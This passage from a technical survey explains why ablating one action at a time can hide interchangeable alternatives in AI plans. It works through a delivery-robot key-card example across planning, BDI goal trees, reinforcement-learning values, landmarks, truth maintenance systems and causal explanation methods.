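Replanning can find routes that are not in the plan. In the method of Krarup and colleagues, a user who asks why the robot uses the lift gets a second plan, in which the robot takes the card and uses the service door. The interface shows the two plans side by side, with colors marking which actions stayed the same, moved, appeared or disappeared. Here, using the lift disappears, using the door appears and taking the card stays the same. An attentive user can infer that the card works for both the lift and the door.

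The user can then forbid the door as well. Because the planner keeps the earlier constraint, the two questions together form a joint ablation, which reveals the disjunctive dependency.

This works only if the user keeps forbidding each replacement action. If the user asks the most natural question, why the robot takes the card, the answer is the reception plan, with a loss of 6. The door appears in neither the original plan nor the reception plan, so the user has no reason to ask about it. If there were five equally good entrances, the user would have to forbid all five, and the first four answers would show no loss. Many people would stop early and conclude that the choice of entrance has nothing to do with the card.

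The same paper sketches a repeated search of this kind, but for a different purpose. When a user asks why the plan does not include some action, the planner has to add that action, even though it may have no useful effect. In the warehouse example, a user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4. In the new plan, Tom sets up the shelf and then carries on as before without using it, so the plan takes 23.004 time units instead of 20.003.

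To prevent this, Krarup and colleagues require a chain of effects leading from the added action to the goal. The planner then has Tom carry a pallet to shelf 4, put it down there and pick it up again before delivering it. Setting up the shelf now passes the removal test, because Tom cannot put the pallet down on a shelf that nobody has set up. But the plan still works without the whole detour of setting up the shelf, putting the pallet down and picking it up. With the detour, the plan takes 29.003 units.

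Krarup and colleagues call a group of actions like this a redundancy set. They suggest forbidding one action in the set, replanning, finding the redundancy sets in the new plan, and repeating this until the added action makes a real contribution or there are no more sets to try. They do not run this search, and it concerns actions that a user wants to add. It also corrects the opposite of masking, as in the plan that fills a cup, empties it and fills it again. Still, a similar loop could look for hidden routes. It would forbid the lift, then forbid the door that replaces it, and stop when the robot no longer takes the card.

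Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, offer a way to explain why the new plan is worse than the old one. They remove details from two similar planning problems until the difference in the quality of their solutions is as small as possible. For the plans with and without the lift, their method would presumably identify the different rewards at the two entrances. That explains the loss of 1 but does not show how much the robot gains by getting into the office.

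### Goal trees

Belief-desire-intention agents, which researchers describe in terms of what they believe, want and intend to do, usually choose from options that a programmer has written in advance. A goal tree represents these options. Its leaves are actions, and every other node is a goal with smaller goals or actions below it. The agent has to do everything below an AND node, but it chooses one option below an OR node.

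In Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues' *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), an academic called Jo wants coffee while visiting another university. He can get bad free coffee from the kitchen, good free coffee from his colleague Ann's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. If he goes to the shop, the explanation can include three kinds of reason: what made that option possible (Jo had money), what ruled out other options (Ann was not in her office), and a preference among the options that remained (Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's). If he had already tried and failed to get coffee from Ann, the explanation would include that too.

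The tree stores the alternatives, so the explanation can include a second route without replanning. A nearly perfect backup appears the same way as a poor one, as an available option that the agent liked less.

The coffee example even includes interchangeable enablers. The kitchen machine requires a staff card, and either the agent's own card or a colleague's will do. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, considers an agent that used its own card. If the user simply asks why the agent got its own card, the answer has six parts:

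- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only the second and fifth parts of the six-part answer remain. The full answer therefore covers both why the agent needed a card and why it chose this one.

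The explanation depends on how the programmer arranged the tree. Suppose the delivery robot first chooses between the office and reception. If it chooses the office, it takes the card and then chooses an entrance. The card comes before the choice of entrance, so the method can connect it to the goal of getting into the office. Suppose instead that the programmer wrote three complete options: card and lift, card and door, or reception. The robot behaves the same way, but the card is now a step in the lift option. The explanation is then that the robot took the card to use the lift, which it preferred to the door. The user does not learn that the door also requires the card.

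A tree also leaves out any route the programmer did not think of, though a planner may find it. A full list of alternatives can make an explanation long. In a second user study by Winikoff and colleagues, participants liked explanations that included preferences, but they did not prefer those with links of the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later", which would convey what a card is for. Winikoff's 2026 study found some evidence that people prefer the shorter, contrastive answers. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than no explanation.

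### Gaps between action values

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards and may have no explicit plan or goal tree, but its training often produces action values. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

One way to find an agent's most important decisions is to look for states where these values differ widely. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) starts from the value of the best action minus the value of the worst, a score it traces to a 2016 paper by Amir and others. Another possible score subtracts the value of the second-best action instead. The table compares the two scores for the delivery robot, whose options once it holds the card are the lift, the door and reception, in that order.

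| Situation | Action values | Best minus second best | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holds the card | 10, 9, 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Same, but the door is as good as the lift | 10, 10, 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Same, but there is no door | 10, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Same as the first row, plus a disastrous option | 10, 9, 3, −20 | 1 | 30 |
| Robot has not taken a card yet | 9, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Same, but there are two equally good cards | 9, 9, 3 | 0 | 6 |

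The gap to the second-best action is the loss from blocking the best one, so a good backup masks the best action's contribution. The gap to the worst action does not shrink when there is a backup, and it stays at 6 when the robot can choose between two cards. But it is 7 with or without the service door, so we cannot use it to tell whether a backup exists. It also grows when we add a terrible option the robot would never choose. Neither gap connects the card to the entrances, because each compares actions in a single state.

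Clifford and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They note that a state is less critical if several actions are good, even when the gap to the worst action is large. They therefore multiply the gap by a second term, for which they test several candidates.

One candidate measures how many standard deviations the chosen action's value lies above the average. For the lift, this is 0.86 when the door is worth 9 and would be 1.41 if the door were worth only 3, so the measure responds to the backup. Another candidate measures how strongly the policy concentrates on a single action. It responds to the backup only if the policy sometimes uses it, because a policy that always takes the lift gets the highest possible score however good the door is.

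They choose the candidate that scores a state by its value relative to the value of the final state. This measures how close the agent is to its goal and does not compare the available actions. They prefer it because it is best at picking out successful runs from a mixed collection. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, its five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207, compared with 188 with the standard-deviation term and 117 with the original gap alone. These results support using the score to rank runs, but they are not evidence that it distinguishes decisions that have a backup from those that don't.

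To explain the top-ranked run, Clifford and colleagues take each state in turn, make the agent choose a different action there, and then let it follow its policy. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, every alternative to the best run took longer. They conclude that the agent's path was better than the alternatives. The key-card run would pass the same check, but because the check blocks only one action at a time, it would not show that the card serves both entrances.

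The ban also applies at only one state. If the robot cannot enter the lift at one moment but can wait and enter it at the next, the measured loss reflects only the delay. An action with no substitute can therefore look unimportant because the agent can take it later.

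## Which dependencies do single ablations fail to show?

We can write the plan's dependencies as a formula to work out which ones a single ablation can miss and how many elements a test has to block to find them. AND joins things the robot needs together, and OR joins things that can replace each other. To get the parcel into the office, the robot needs the key card (K) and either the lift (L) or the service door (D), so the formula is K AND (L OR D).

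### Routes and minimal blocking sets

Multiplying the formula out gives (K AND L) OR (K AND D). Each bracket is a route, so the routes are {K, L} and {K, D}. The original formula requires both a card and an entrance, so the robot cannot reach the office if it has no way to meet one of these requirements. The minimal blocking sets are therefore {K} and {L, D}.

We can also compute either list from the other. To keep the robot out of the office, we have to block at least one action in every route, because any route we leave alone still works. The minimal blocking sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the routes, where a hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a list. Blocking K stops both routes. If we don't block K, we have to block both L and D, because each is in only one route. Conversely, every route must contain at least one action from each minimal blocking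 set, because otherwise the route would still work after we blocked that whole set. Taking K from {K} and either L or D from {L, D} gives us the two routes again.

The table shows both lists for several versions of the building. K2 is a second card. In the last row, the service door leads to a gate that either a guard (G) or a code (C) can open.

| What the robot needs | Routes | Minimal blocking sets |
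|---|---|---|
| K AND L | {K, L} | {K}, {L} |
| K AND (L OR D) | {K, L}, {K, D} | {K}, {L, D} |
| (K OR K2) AND (L OR D) | {K, L}, {K, D}, {K2, L}, {K2, D} | {K, K2}, {L, D} |
| K AND (L OR (D AND (G OR C))) | {K, L}, {K, D, G}, {K, D, C} | {K}, {L, D}, {L, G, C} |

A plan can have far more routes than minimal blocking sets, or far fewer. A plan with ten stages and two interchangeable actions at each stage has 1,024 routes but only ten minimal blocking sets. A plan with two routes of ten actions each that share no actions has 100 minimal blocking sets, one for each way of picking one action from each route.

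All this assumes that making an extra action available never makes the result worse. That holds for blocking with an optimal planner but not for deletion, because deleting a further step can repair a plan, as in the example where a cup is filled twice.

Some planners already use the relationship between the two lists. A disjunctive action landmark is a set of actions of which every plan must use at least one, so blocking the whole set makes the task unsolvable. In *Minimal Landmarks for Optimal Delete-Free Planning*, Haslum, Slaney and Thiébaux (2012) generate minimal landmarks of this type and look for the minimum-cost hitting set. If no action ever makes a fact false, this hitting set contains exactly the actions of an optimal plan. Finding it can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete (Helmert and Röger, 2024, *Planning and Optimization* course).

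### How many elements must a test block?

To show that an action X matters, we have to find a set of other actions (possibly empty) that we can block without stopping the robot from reaching the office, but where blocking X too does stop it. The enlarged set must then contain a minimal blocking set. X must belong to this minimal set, because otherwise the robot would have failed before we blocked X.

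A test therefore cannot reveal an action's role if it blocks fewer elements than the smallest minimal blocking set containing that action. That set has one element for the card and two for the lift or the service door. An action in no minimal blocking set is also in no route, so no test will reveal a role for it.

When alternatives are nested, we may need to block more elements at once to reveal a dependency. In the building with the gate, the guard's smallest blocking set is {L, G, C}. If we block only the guard, the robot uses the lift. If we block the guard and the lift, it uses the code, and if we block the guard and the code, it uses the lift. Blocking the guard and the card does keep the robot out, but so does blocking the card alone, so we learn nothing about the guard from that pair.

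The same rule covers goals that need any *k* of *n* elements. Suppose it takes two robots to carry a crate, and four are available. The crate still moves if any two are out of order, so we have to block three to stop it. In general, each minimal blocking set has *n* − *k* + 1 members, which is one if the goal needs every element (AND) and *n* if any single element is enough (OR).

So far we have treated the result as yes or no. When plans have values, we can choose a level of reward and check whether the robot still reaches it. The table does this for the three plans in the key-card example, which are worth 9 (lift), 8 (service door) and 3 (reception, R).

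| Result we ask about | Routes | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of at least 9 | {K, L} | {K}, {L} |
| Reward of at least 8 | {K, L}, {K, D} | {K}, {L, D} |
| Reward of at least 3 | {K, L}, {K, D}, {R} | {K, R}, {L, D, R} |

A backup that yields less reward than the original therefore masks only part of a dependency. Blocking only the lift shows that the robot needs it to get a reward of 9, but not that it contributes to getting a reward of 8. Partial masking is perhaps more likely to mislead than complete masking, because a loss of 1 looks like the ordinary effect of a minor action, whereas a loss of exactly zero may make someone suspect a backup.

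### Interaction terms

The drop for a set of actions is the loss in value when we block all of them. The interaction term for a set is its drop minus the interaction terms of all its smaller non-empty subsets. For a single action, the term equals the drop. For the lift and the door together, it is 5, as before.

Suppose the building also has a freight hoist, H, which needs the same card and gives a reward of 8. The plan that uses the hoist is worth 7 after the cost of the card.

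| Blocked | Best remaining plan | Drop | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Service door | 1 | 1 |
| D | Lift | 0 | 0 |
| H | Lift | 0 | 0 |
| L and D | Hoist | 2 | 1 |
| L and H | Service door | 1 | 0 |
| D and H | Lift | 0 | 0 |
| L, D and H | Reception | 6 | 4 |

We can also calculate the three-way term directly from the drops. The method is inclusion and exclusion, which adds and subtracts the drops of smaller and smaller subsets in turn:

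I(L, D, H) = drop(LDH) − drop(LD) − drop(LH) − drop(DH) + drop(L) + drop(D) + drop(H)

= 6 − 2 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4

The terms in the table add up to 6, the full value of getting into the office rather than going to reception. Tests of single actions and pairs account for only 2 of that 6. Adding the hoist reduced the term for the pair of lift and door from 5 to 1, although neither entrance changed.

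The robot's options, ranked by value, are the lift (9), the door (8), the hoist (7) and reception (3). Blocking the lift lowers the value from 9 to 8. The value falls to 7 only if we also block the door, and to 3 only if we block all three entrances. These drops of 1, 1 and 4 are the three non-zero terms. The largest is the drop from the hoist to reception, so most of the loss appears only in the test that blocks all three entrances.

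### What the sign means

For two actions, the sign of the interaction term shows how they are related. If they can replace each other, the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops, so the term is positive. If the robot needs both, the joint drop is smaller than the sum, so the term is negative. In a building with only a lift, the drop is 6 whether the card, the lift or both are blocked, because either block alone causes the full loss. The term is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6. If the two actions serve separate deliveries whose rewards add up, the term is zero. The same comparison can distinguish AND from OR gates in neural networks.

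However, the pair term can also be zero when two routes are alternatives (an OR). The lift and the hoist are alternative ways into the office, but their pair term is zero because the service door still gives access when both are removed.

The sign is less informative for sets of three or more. Suppose getting into the office is worth 6 more than the next best option, and compare three cases:

| What the goal needs | Drop for one | Drop for two | Drop for three | Three-way term |
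|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three actions | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Any two of three actions | 0 | 6 | 6 | −12 |
| All three actions | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The three-way term is the same for a pure OR as for a pure AND. We can tell them apart only by looking at the smaller tests, where the drops from removing one action at a time add up to 0 for the OR and 18 for the AND. In the two-of-three case, the term is twice as large as the total value at stake. Calculating an action's share of the credit therefore requires a separate rule, such as the Shapley value, rather than an interaction term.

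### The cost of testing every combination

If we don't know how large the blocking sets are, we may have to try every combination. With 20 elements, there are 20 singles, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but 1,048,576 subsets in total. If the planner takes one second per test, the singles, pairs and triples together take less than 23 minutes, while testing every subset takes about 12 days. With 40 elements, testing every subset would take almost 35,000 years.

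Many of these tests are unnecessary. If blocking the card keeps the robot out, we don't have to test any larger set that includes the card. And if the robot still gets in when we block five actions, it will also get in when we block only some of them. But these shortcuts don't always help enough, because there can be a huge number of minimal blocking sets to find. A goal that needs any 11 of 20 elements has 184,756 of them, each with ten members.

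### Labels that list every minimal support

A reasoning system can record these sets as it works instead of discovering them through ablation. In the 1980s, researchers were building truth maintenance systems, which track what a problem-solving program treats as true and why. When the program draws an inference, the system stores it as a justification that links the conclusion to the facts behind it. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system of the time in which a conclusion could have several justifications, but the system picked one as the current support and explored only one consistent set of assumptions at a time. Looking up the current support for "the parcel reaches the office" might therefore have shown the lift but not the door.

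De Kleer's alternative labels every conclusion with all the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows. If we treat the availability of each action as an assumption, the label for the delivery is {K, L}, {K, D}, which are the routes.

The system builds labels step by step as justifications come in. One of de Kleer's examples uses five assumptions, A to E. The program knows that *x* + *y* = 1, which has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and that *x* = 1, which has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. It also knows that A, B and E contradict one another. When it infers that *y* = 0, the system works out the new label as follows:

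1. It takes one set from each label and merges them, in every possible way. This gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}.
2. It removes {A, B, C, D}, because the smaller set {A, B, C} is already enough.
3. It removes {A, B, D, E}, because it contains the contradiction.

The label for *y* = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. The system merges sets to handle AND. If several justifications support the same conclusion, it handles OR by pooling the sets they produce, then removing the unnecessary ones.

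We can use the label to predict the result of any ablation without running the program again. The conclusion survives if at least one set in the label contains none of the assumptions we remove. Here it survives if we remove A, D or E alone, but not if we remove A and D together. The minimal blocking sets are {B}, {C}, {A, D} and {A, E}.

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ combinations, but de Kleer considered the method practical even for 1,000 assumptions. The system stores only minimal sets, and contradictions tend to show up in small sets, which rule out large parts of the search. He allowed for exceptions when a problem has a huge number of solutions. A plan with 20 stages and two options at each is one such problem. Its label would contain 1,048,576 routes, although its minimal blocking sets are just 20 pairs of actions.

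A label is also complete only relative to the justifications the program has supplied. If nobody has recorded that the card opens the service door, the label contains only the lift.

### Conflicts between goals

Another approach stores the equivalent of blocking sets. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) study planning tasks where no plan can achieve every goal. They compute minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together but that become achievable if any one goal is dropped. In one example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. We would never find this conflict if we required only one or two deliveries at a time.

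A goal in this framework can also concern the actions in the plan, such as "do not use this road", so we can express a block as a goal. Suppose the delivery robot has four goals: reach the office, don't take the card, don't use the lift and don't use the door. There are two minimal conflicts. Reaching the office conflicts with not taking the card, and it also conflicts with avoiding both the lift and the door. Removing the office goal from each conflict leaves the minimal blocking sets {K} and {L, D}.

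The routes appear when we ask how to resolve the conflicts. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define a minimal correction set as a set of goals that we can give up to make the rest achievable, where giving up only part of the set is not enough. They note that these are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. For the robot, we can give up on reaching the office, allow the card and the lift, or allow the card and the door.

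Large conflicts occur in actual planning tasks. In a delivery task with two trucks, Eifler and colleagues consider six properties a user might want, such as avoiding a road with heavy traffic or delivering two packages with the same truck. They find seven minimal conflicts, all with three members, so testing every pair would reveal none of them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) uses a similar task with 11 properties and ten minimal conflicts. Five of these have two members, four have three and one has four. No property is impossible by itself, and testing all 55 pairs would reveal only half the conflicts.

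Eifler and colleagues find the conflicts by starting with all the goals and removing them one at a time, or by starting with none and adding them. They call a planner to check each set and skip sets whose result follows from one already checked. In the worst case, the number of calls still grows exponentially with the number of goals. Most of the standard tasks they tried had few conflicts, but one task in Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, had 3,060, probably because the balls are interchangeable. If the robot can deliver only a certain number of balls, every set with one more ball than that is a separate conflict.

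A faster method searches the possible states only once and tracks which goals can be achieved together. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues tested it in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*. With the cost limit set at 75 percent of the best known plan's cost, it found all the conflicts in 745 of 1,517 tasks, while the earlier method did so in 522.

Even a complete list may be hard to use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals of different values. The task had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets, which participants could ask about through either fixed templates or a language model. Only 19 participants found the best combination of goals. Fouilhé and colleagues recommend selecting and summarizing explanations, but add that giving more than one may be better when an effect is overdetermined.

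Sometimes one sentence can replace the whole list of conflicts. In a task based on the card game Freecell, the four goals are to finish the four suits, and every set of three suits is a minimal conflict. Eifler and colleagues suggest telling the user that "it is only possible to finish two card suits". Unlike a list of the four conflicts, this makes clear that the suits are interchangeable. They believe a program could recognize such symmetries automatically but leave this for future work.

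## How can hidden alternatives be detected?

Labels and lists of conflicts show a plan's alternatives directly, but many planners return only a plan. We then have to run tests to find the alternatives, and there are usually too many combinations to try them all, so we have to choose which to test. In the key-card example, the robot's best plan is to take the card (K) and use the lift (L), for a total of 9. The revealing test is to block the lift and the service door (D) together, but it is hard to find such a group without already knowing about it.

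### Blocking groups and comparing them with controls

If we suspect that certain actions can replace each other, we can test them by joint ablation:

1. Choose a group of suspected alternatives, such as all the actions that make the same fact true.
2. Block the whole group, replan and record the loss.
3. Repeat this with control groups of the same size, whose members have similar single losses and similar positions in the plan.
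4. Subtract the single losses from each joint loss and compare the groups.

The controls are needed because removing more elements usually does more damage anyway. Suppose a robot makes ten separate deliveries worth 2 each. Blocking any two loses 4, although none can replace another. A joint loss of 4 is evidence of a hidden alternative only if similar pairs lose less.

The table gives the result for every pair in the key-card example. R stands for leaving the parcel at reception, and a robot that delivers nothing gets 0.

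| Blocked pair | Joint loss | Sum of single losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and D | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| K and L | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| K and D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| K and R | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| L and R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D and R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking any of three pairs loses 6, but in two of them the card accounts for the whole loss. Only the last column distinguishes the two entrances from those two pairs. It also shows that reception is a backup for the card, which is why blocking the card alone loses 6 and not 9.

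Testing every pair of *n* actions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 runs of the planner. Blocking a large group and then shrinking it often takes fewer runs. We make the blocked actions available again one at a time, and block an action again only if the robot could get into the office with it. The actions still blocked at the end form a minimal blocking set, and finding it takes at most one run per action. Which set we find depends on the order in which we release the actions. If we start with K, L and D blocked, releasing K first leaves {L, D}, while releasing L first leaves {K}. Each pass finds only one set, so we need several passes in different orders.

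Joint ablation fails if the group leaves out an alternative. In the building with a freight hoist, blocking both the lift and the door loses only 2, because the robot uses the hoist. A small joint loss therefore doesn't rule out a further backup.

### Restoring one element at a time

A restoration test starts with several elements blocked and restores one. With both entrances blocked, the best plan is worth 3. Restoring the lift raises this to 9 and restoring the door raises it to 8, so the test detects both entrances, although blocking the door alone did not lower the best plan's value.

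The test fails if we also block the card, because restoring the lift gains nothing without the card, and restoring the card gains nothing without an entrance. Restoring one decision at a time misses cases where two decisions are both needed (ANDs), just as ablating one at a time misses cases where either is enough (ORs). We have to restore a whole route to see a gain. Restoring K and L together gives 9, and restoring K and D gives 8, but restoring L and D still gives 3. Researchers who study neural networks call a similar pair of tests noising and denoising.

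Whether it is better to block actions or restore them depends on the plan. If any one of ten actions is enough, we have to block all ten to stop the robot but restore only one to get it moving again. If a plan has ten stages with two interchangeable actions at each, we can stop the robot by blocking both actions at any one stage, but if every action starts out blocked, we have to restore ten, one for each stage.

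A minimal blocking set is the ideal starting point, because restoring any one of its members brings the result back. If restoring a member changes nothing, that member was unnecessary. We can therefore check a suspected set by restoring each member in a separate run.

The gains are not shares of the total. The lift's gain of 6 and the door's gain of 5 add up to 11, but getting into the office is worth only 6 more than going to reception.

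### Replanning until no route remains

Group tests and restoration tests both need a list of suspects. The planner can supply one, because each time we block something it reveals the route it would use instead. The procedure is:

1. Find a plan that reaches the goal.
2. For each action in it, block that action and replan.
3. If the new plan still reaches the goal, repeat step 2 with its actions, keeping the earlier blocks in place. If there is no such plan, record the blocked set.
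4. Try smaller sets before larger ones. Skip any set that repeats an earlier test or contains a set already recorded.

Raymond Reiter published this kind of search in 1987 to diagnose faulty equipment. His method starts from sets of components that cannot all be working and finds the minimal hitting sets, which are the possible diagnoses. In a plan, the routes correspond to the starting sets and the minimal blocking sets to the diagnoses.

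| Blocked | Plan that reaches the office | What we do next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K, L | Block K, and separately block L |
| K | None | Record {K} |
| L | K, D | Add D to the block. Skip K and L, which contains {K} |
| L and D | None | Record {L, D} |

This takes four runs of the planner instead of the eight needed to test every subset. With a second card, it takes six instead of 16. The reduction in runs grows with the size of the task because we never block an action that the current plan doesn't use. Suppose 200 actions are available and every plan uses ten of them. Finding all minimal blocking sets of up to three actions takes at most 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 runs, whereas testing every set of up to three takes over 1.3 million.

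The search still takes a lot of computation when there are many alternatives, since five equally good entrances must all be blocked at once. Each branch also ends with showing that no plan exists, the hardest task for a planner. If the planner runs out of time, we can't conclude that there is no route. And if we stop the search early, the hitting sets of the routes found so far may not be blocking sets. If we had found only the route {K, L}, for example, we would wrongly conclude that blocking the lift keeps the robot out.

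### Landmarks

Some planning methods find alternatives without blocking any actions. They look for disjunctive action landmarks, which are sets that contain at least one action from every plan. Blocking a whole set makes the goal unreachable exactly when no plan avoids the set, so the minimal landmarks are the minimal blocking sets.

Much of the research concerns landmarks that are facts instead of actions. As *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022) points out, these include every fact in the initial state and the goal, so some landmarks explain nothing. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) gives the example of a box that has to travel on one of two planes. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, but one of them must be true in every plan, so the pair is a disjunctive landmark. We can turn it into an action landmark by collecting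 all the actions that make either fact true.

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) uses such sets to find shared enablers. It works backward from a landmark to a set of facts, one of which must be achieved first, then looks for a precondition shared by all the ways of achieving them. In the robot's case, it must enter by the lift or the service door, and both require the card. The method keeps the card as a landmark but uses the disjunction only to find it. An explanation should keep both, because the disjunction shows what the card is for.

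*Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) describes a method by Silvia Richter that does keep disjunctions. It builds each one by taking one precondition from every action that could achieve a later landmark. If the lift needed a card and the door needed a code, the method could find that the robot must either have the card or know the code.

A disjunctive landmark, such as the requirement that a package travel in some truck, has the right level of detail to explain why a plan includes a truck at all. It doesn't determine which truck the planner should use. *A Hybrid LP-RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (2014) calls disjunctive landmarks less informative and says they often come from symmetry.

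*The LAMA Planner* cites a proof that deciding whether a single fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as planning itself. The usual way to find landmarks, according to *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016), is to simplify the task, find landmarks there and apply them to the original. A common simplification is to assume that facts never become false once they are true. Every plan for the original task also works in the simplified one, so every landmark found there is also a landmark of the original.

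The landmark-cut method, which Malte Helmert and Carmel Domshlak introduced in 2009, works this way. To run it on the robot, we need costs instead of rewards. Let getting the parcel into the office be worth 11, and let the card cost 1, the lift 1 and the door 2. The two plans are then worth 9 and 8 as before. The method repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the cost of reaching each fact, counting only the most expensive precondition of each action. Having the card costs 1 and delivering to the office costs 2.
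2. Draw an arrow for each action from its most expensive precondition to each fact it makes true.
3. Mark the goal and every fact from which free actions lead to the goal.
4. Collect the actions whose arrows enter the marked area from outside. They form a landmark.
5. Subtract the cost of the cheapest action in the landmark from all its members. Stop when reaching the goal costs nothing.

In the first round, the marked area contains only the goal. The lift and the door lead into it, so the landmark is {L, D}. After the subtraction the lift is free, so in the second round the marked area also includes having the card. Only taking the card leads into it, so the second landmark is {K}. These two quick rounds find both minimal blocking sets without replanning.

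The method can miss some sets, because it is designed to estimate the cost of a plan and stops when the goal's cost reaches zero. In the building where the service door leads to a gate that a guard (G) or a code (C) can open, if every action costs 1, the method finds {L, G, C} and then {K}, but never {L, D}.

The simplification can also make two things that are both required look like alternatives. Suppose each card works only once and the robot has two deliveries to make. It needs both cards, so {K} and {K2} are separate minimal blocking sets. But in the simplified task a used card still works, so one card is enough for both deliveries and the method reports {K, K2}. This set is a landmark, but it isn't minimal, and it wrongly suggests that the cards are interchangeable. Blocking each card alone in the original task exposes the error.

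### Sampling causes and witnesses

Landmarks show what every plan needs, but not which route did the work on a particular occasion. To show that the lift caused the delivery, we had to hold fixed that the robot didn't use the door. The number of possible witnesses, the sets of facts held fixed in this way, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, sample them instead of trying them all. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method can work as follows:

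1. Draw values for everything the causal model leaves to chance.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes to change and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model twice, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with different ones.
4. Count the draw if the actual outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second. A suspect's score is the share of all draws that count and include it among the changed variables.

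Suppose we apply this to the choice of the card and change the availability of the lift, the door or both, each in a third of the draws. The robot leaves the card behind only when we change both, so each entrance scores 1/3. If we change one at a time, both score 0. For the delivery, suppose we take away the lift ride and hold "the door is not used" fixed in half the draws. The ride then scores 1/2. The door scores 0 because adding a trip through it never prevents the delivery.

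The paper gives the example of a bank that checks the credit of only 20 percent of women and rejects everyone it doesn't check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Without witnesses, her credit gets a score of 0.240 and her gender 0.210, although the bank probably never looked at her credit. When the result of the credit check is held fixed in half the draws, her gender gets 0.263 and her credit 0.199.

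Urbaniak and colleagues recommend increasing the number of suspects changed at once and checking whether the ranking changes. To detect masking, it is better to compare the scores themselves. The two entrances both score 0 when we change one at a time and both score 1/3 when we also change them together, so their ranking relative to each other doesn't reveal the masking.

Changing several variables at once also gives a positive score to variables that have no effect, because they sometimes change together with one that does. To correct for this in a test on an artificial model, Urbaniak and colleagues include a variable with no effect and subtract its score from the others. This variable serves the same purpose as a control group in a joint ablation.

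To test for overdetermination, part of that model's outcome depends on the larger of two variables, much as the value of a task depends on the best of several routes. To test for preemption, another part depends on a variable that a gate switches off about half the time. Of the 12 checks the researchers considered, 10 passed. When the two competing variables were close, the larger scored 0.347 higher for producing the outcome, but their scores for being necessary to it did not differ measurably.

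Both failures concern preemption. The gated variable's score rose by 0.139 when the gate opened, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.081 to 0.365, so the rise could be due to chance. The gated variable also scored lower than a comparable variable without a gate. The paper reports these two results as diagnostics and describes the other ten as a full match with theories of causation, which makes the evidence for preemption seem stronger than it is.

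With an hour of computing time, an exact search reached its limit at about 17 variables, while sampling reached its limit at between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. Sampling identified causes correctly at least 85 percent of the time up to a size that the paper gives as about 60 variables in one place and 89 in another.

The main risk is missing a rare combination. Suppose there are 20 suspect actions, five of which are interchangeable entrances, and each draw changes one to five actions, with each number equally likely. The chance that a draw changes exactly the five entrances is 1 in 77,520, so 20,000 draws would miss that combination about 77 percent of the time. If each draw can change up to 20 actions, 17.5 percent of draws include all five entrances, but most of these also change many irrelevant actions.

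### Searching a behavior tree

A robot's control program may already list its alternatives. A behavior tree, for example, has two main types of node. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails. A fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds, so it is an OR. The delivery robot's tree could be a sequence that takes the card and then runs a fallback node with the lift first and the service door second.

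Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, turn a behaviour tree into a causal model and search it for changes that would have produced a different result. The search first tries each change on its own, moves on to pairs only if none of those works, and stops at the smallest number of changes that yields an explanation.

In one example, a fact is true only if two other facts are both true. When both are false, changing either alone has no effect, so the search moves on to changing pairs. It then reports that the first fact is false because both others are, which correctly explains the overdetermined result.

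The stopping rule can miss hidden alternatives, as the delivery robot example shows. If we ask why the parcel reached the office and the model contains only the card and the two entrances, removing the card is enough to prevent the delivery. The search therefore reports the card and stops without trying the entrances together. The full causal model also has a variable for the result of the fallback node, and changing only that variable to failure would also prevent the delivery. The explanation could then include the fallback node's success, meaning that one of the entrances worked. A user would have to ask another question to find out which entrances those are.

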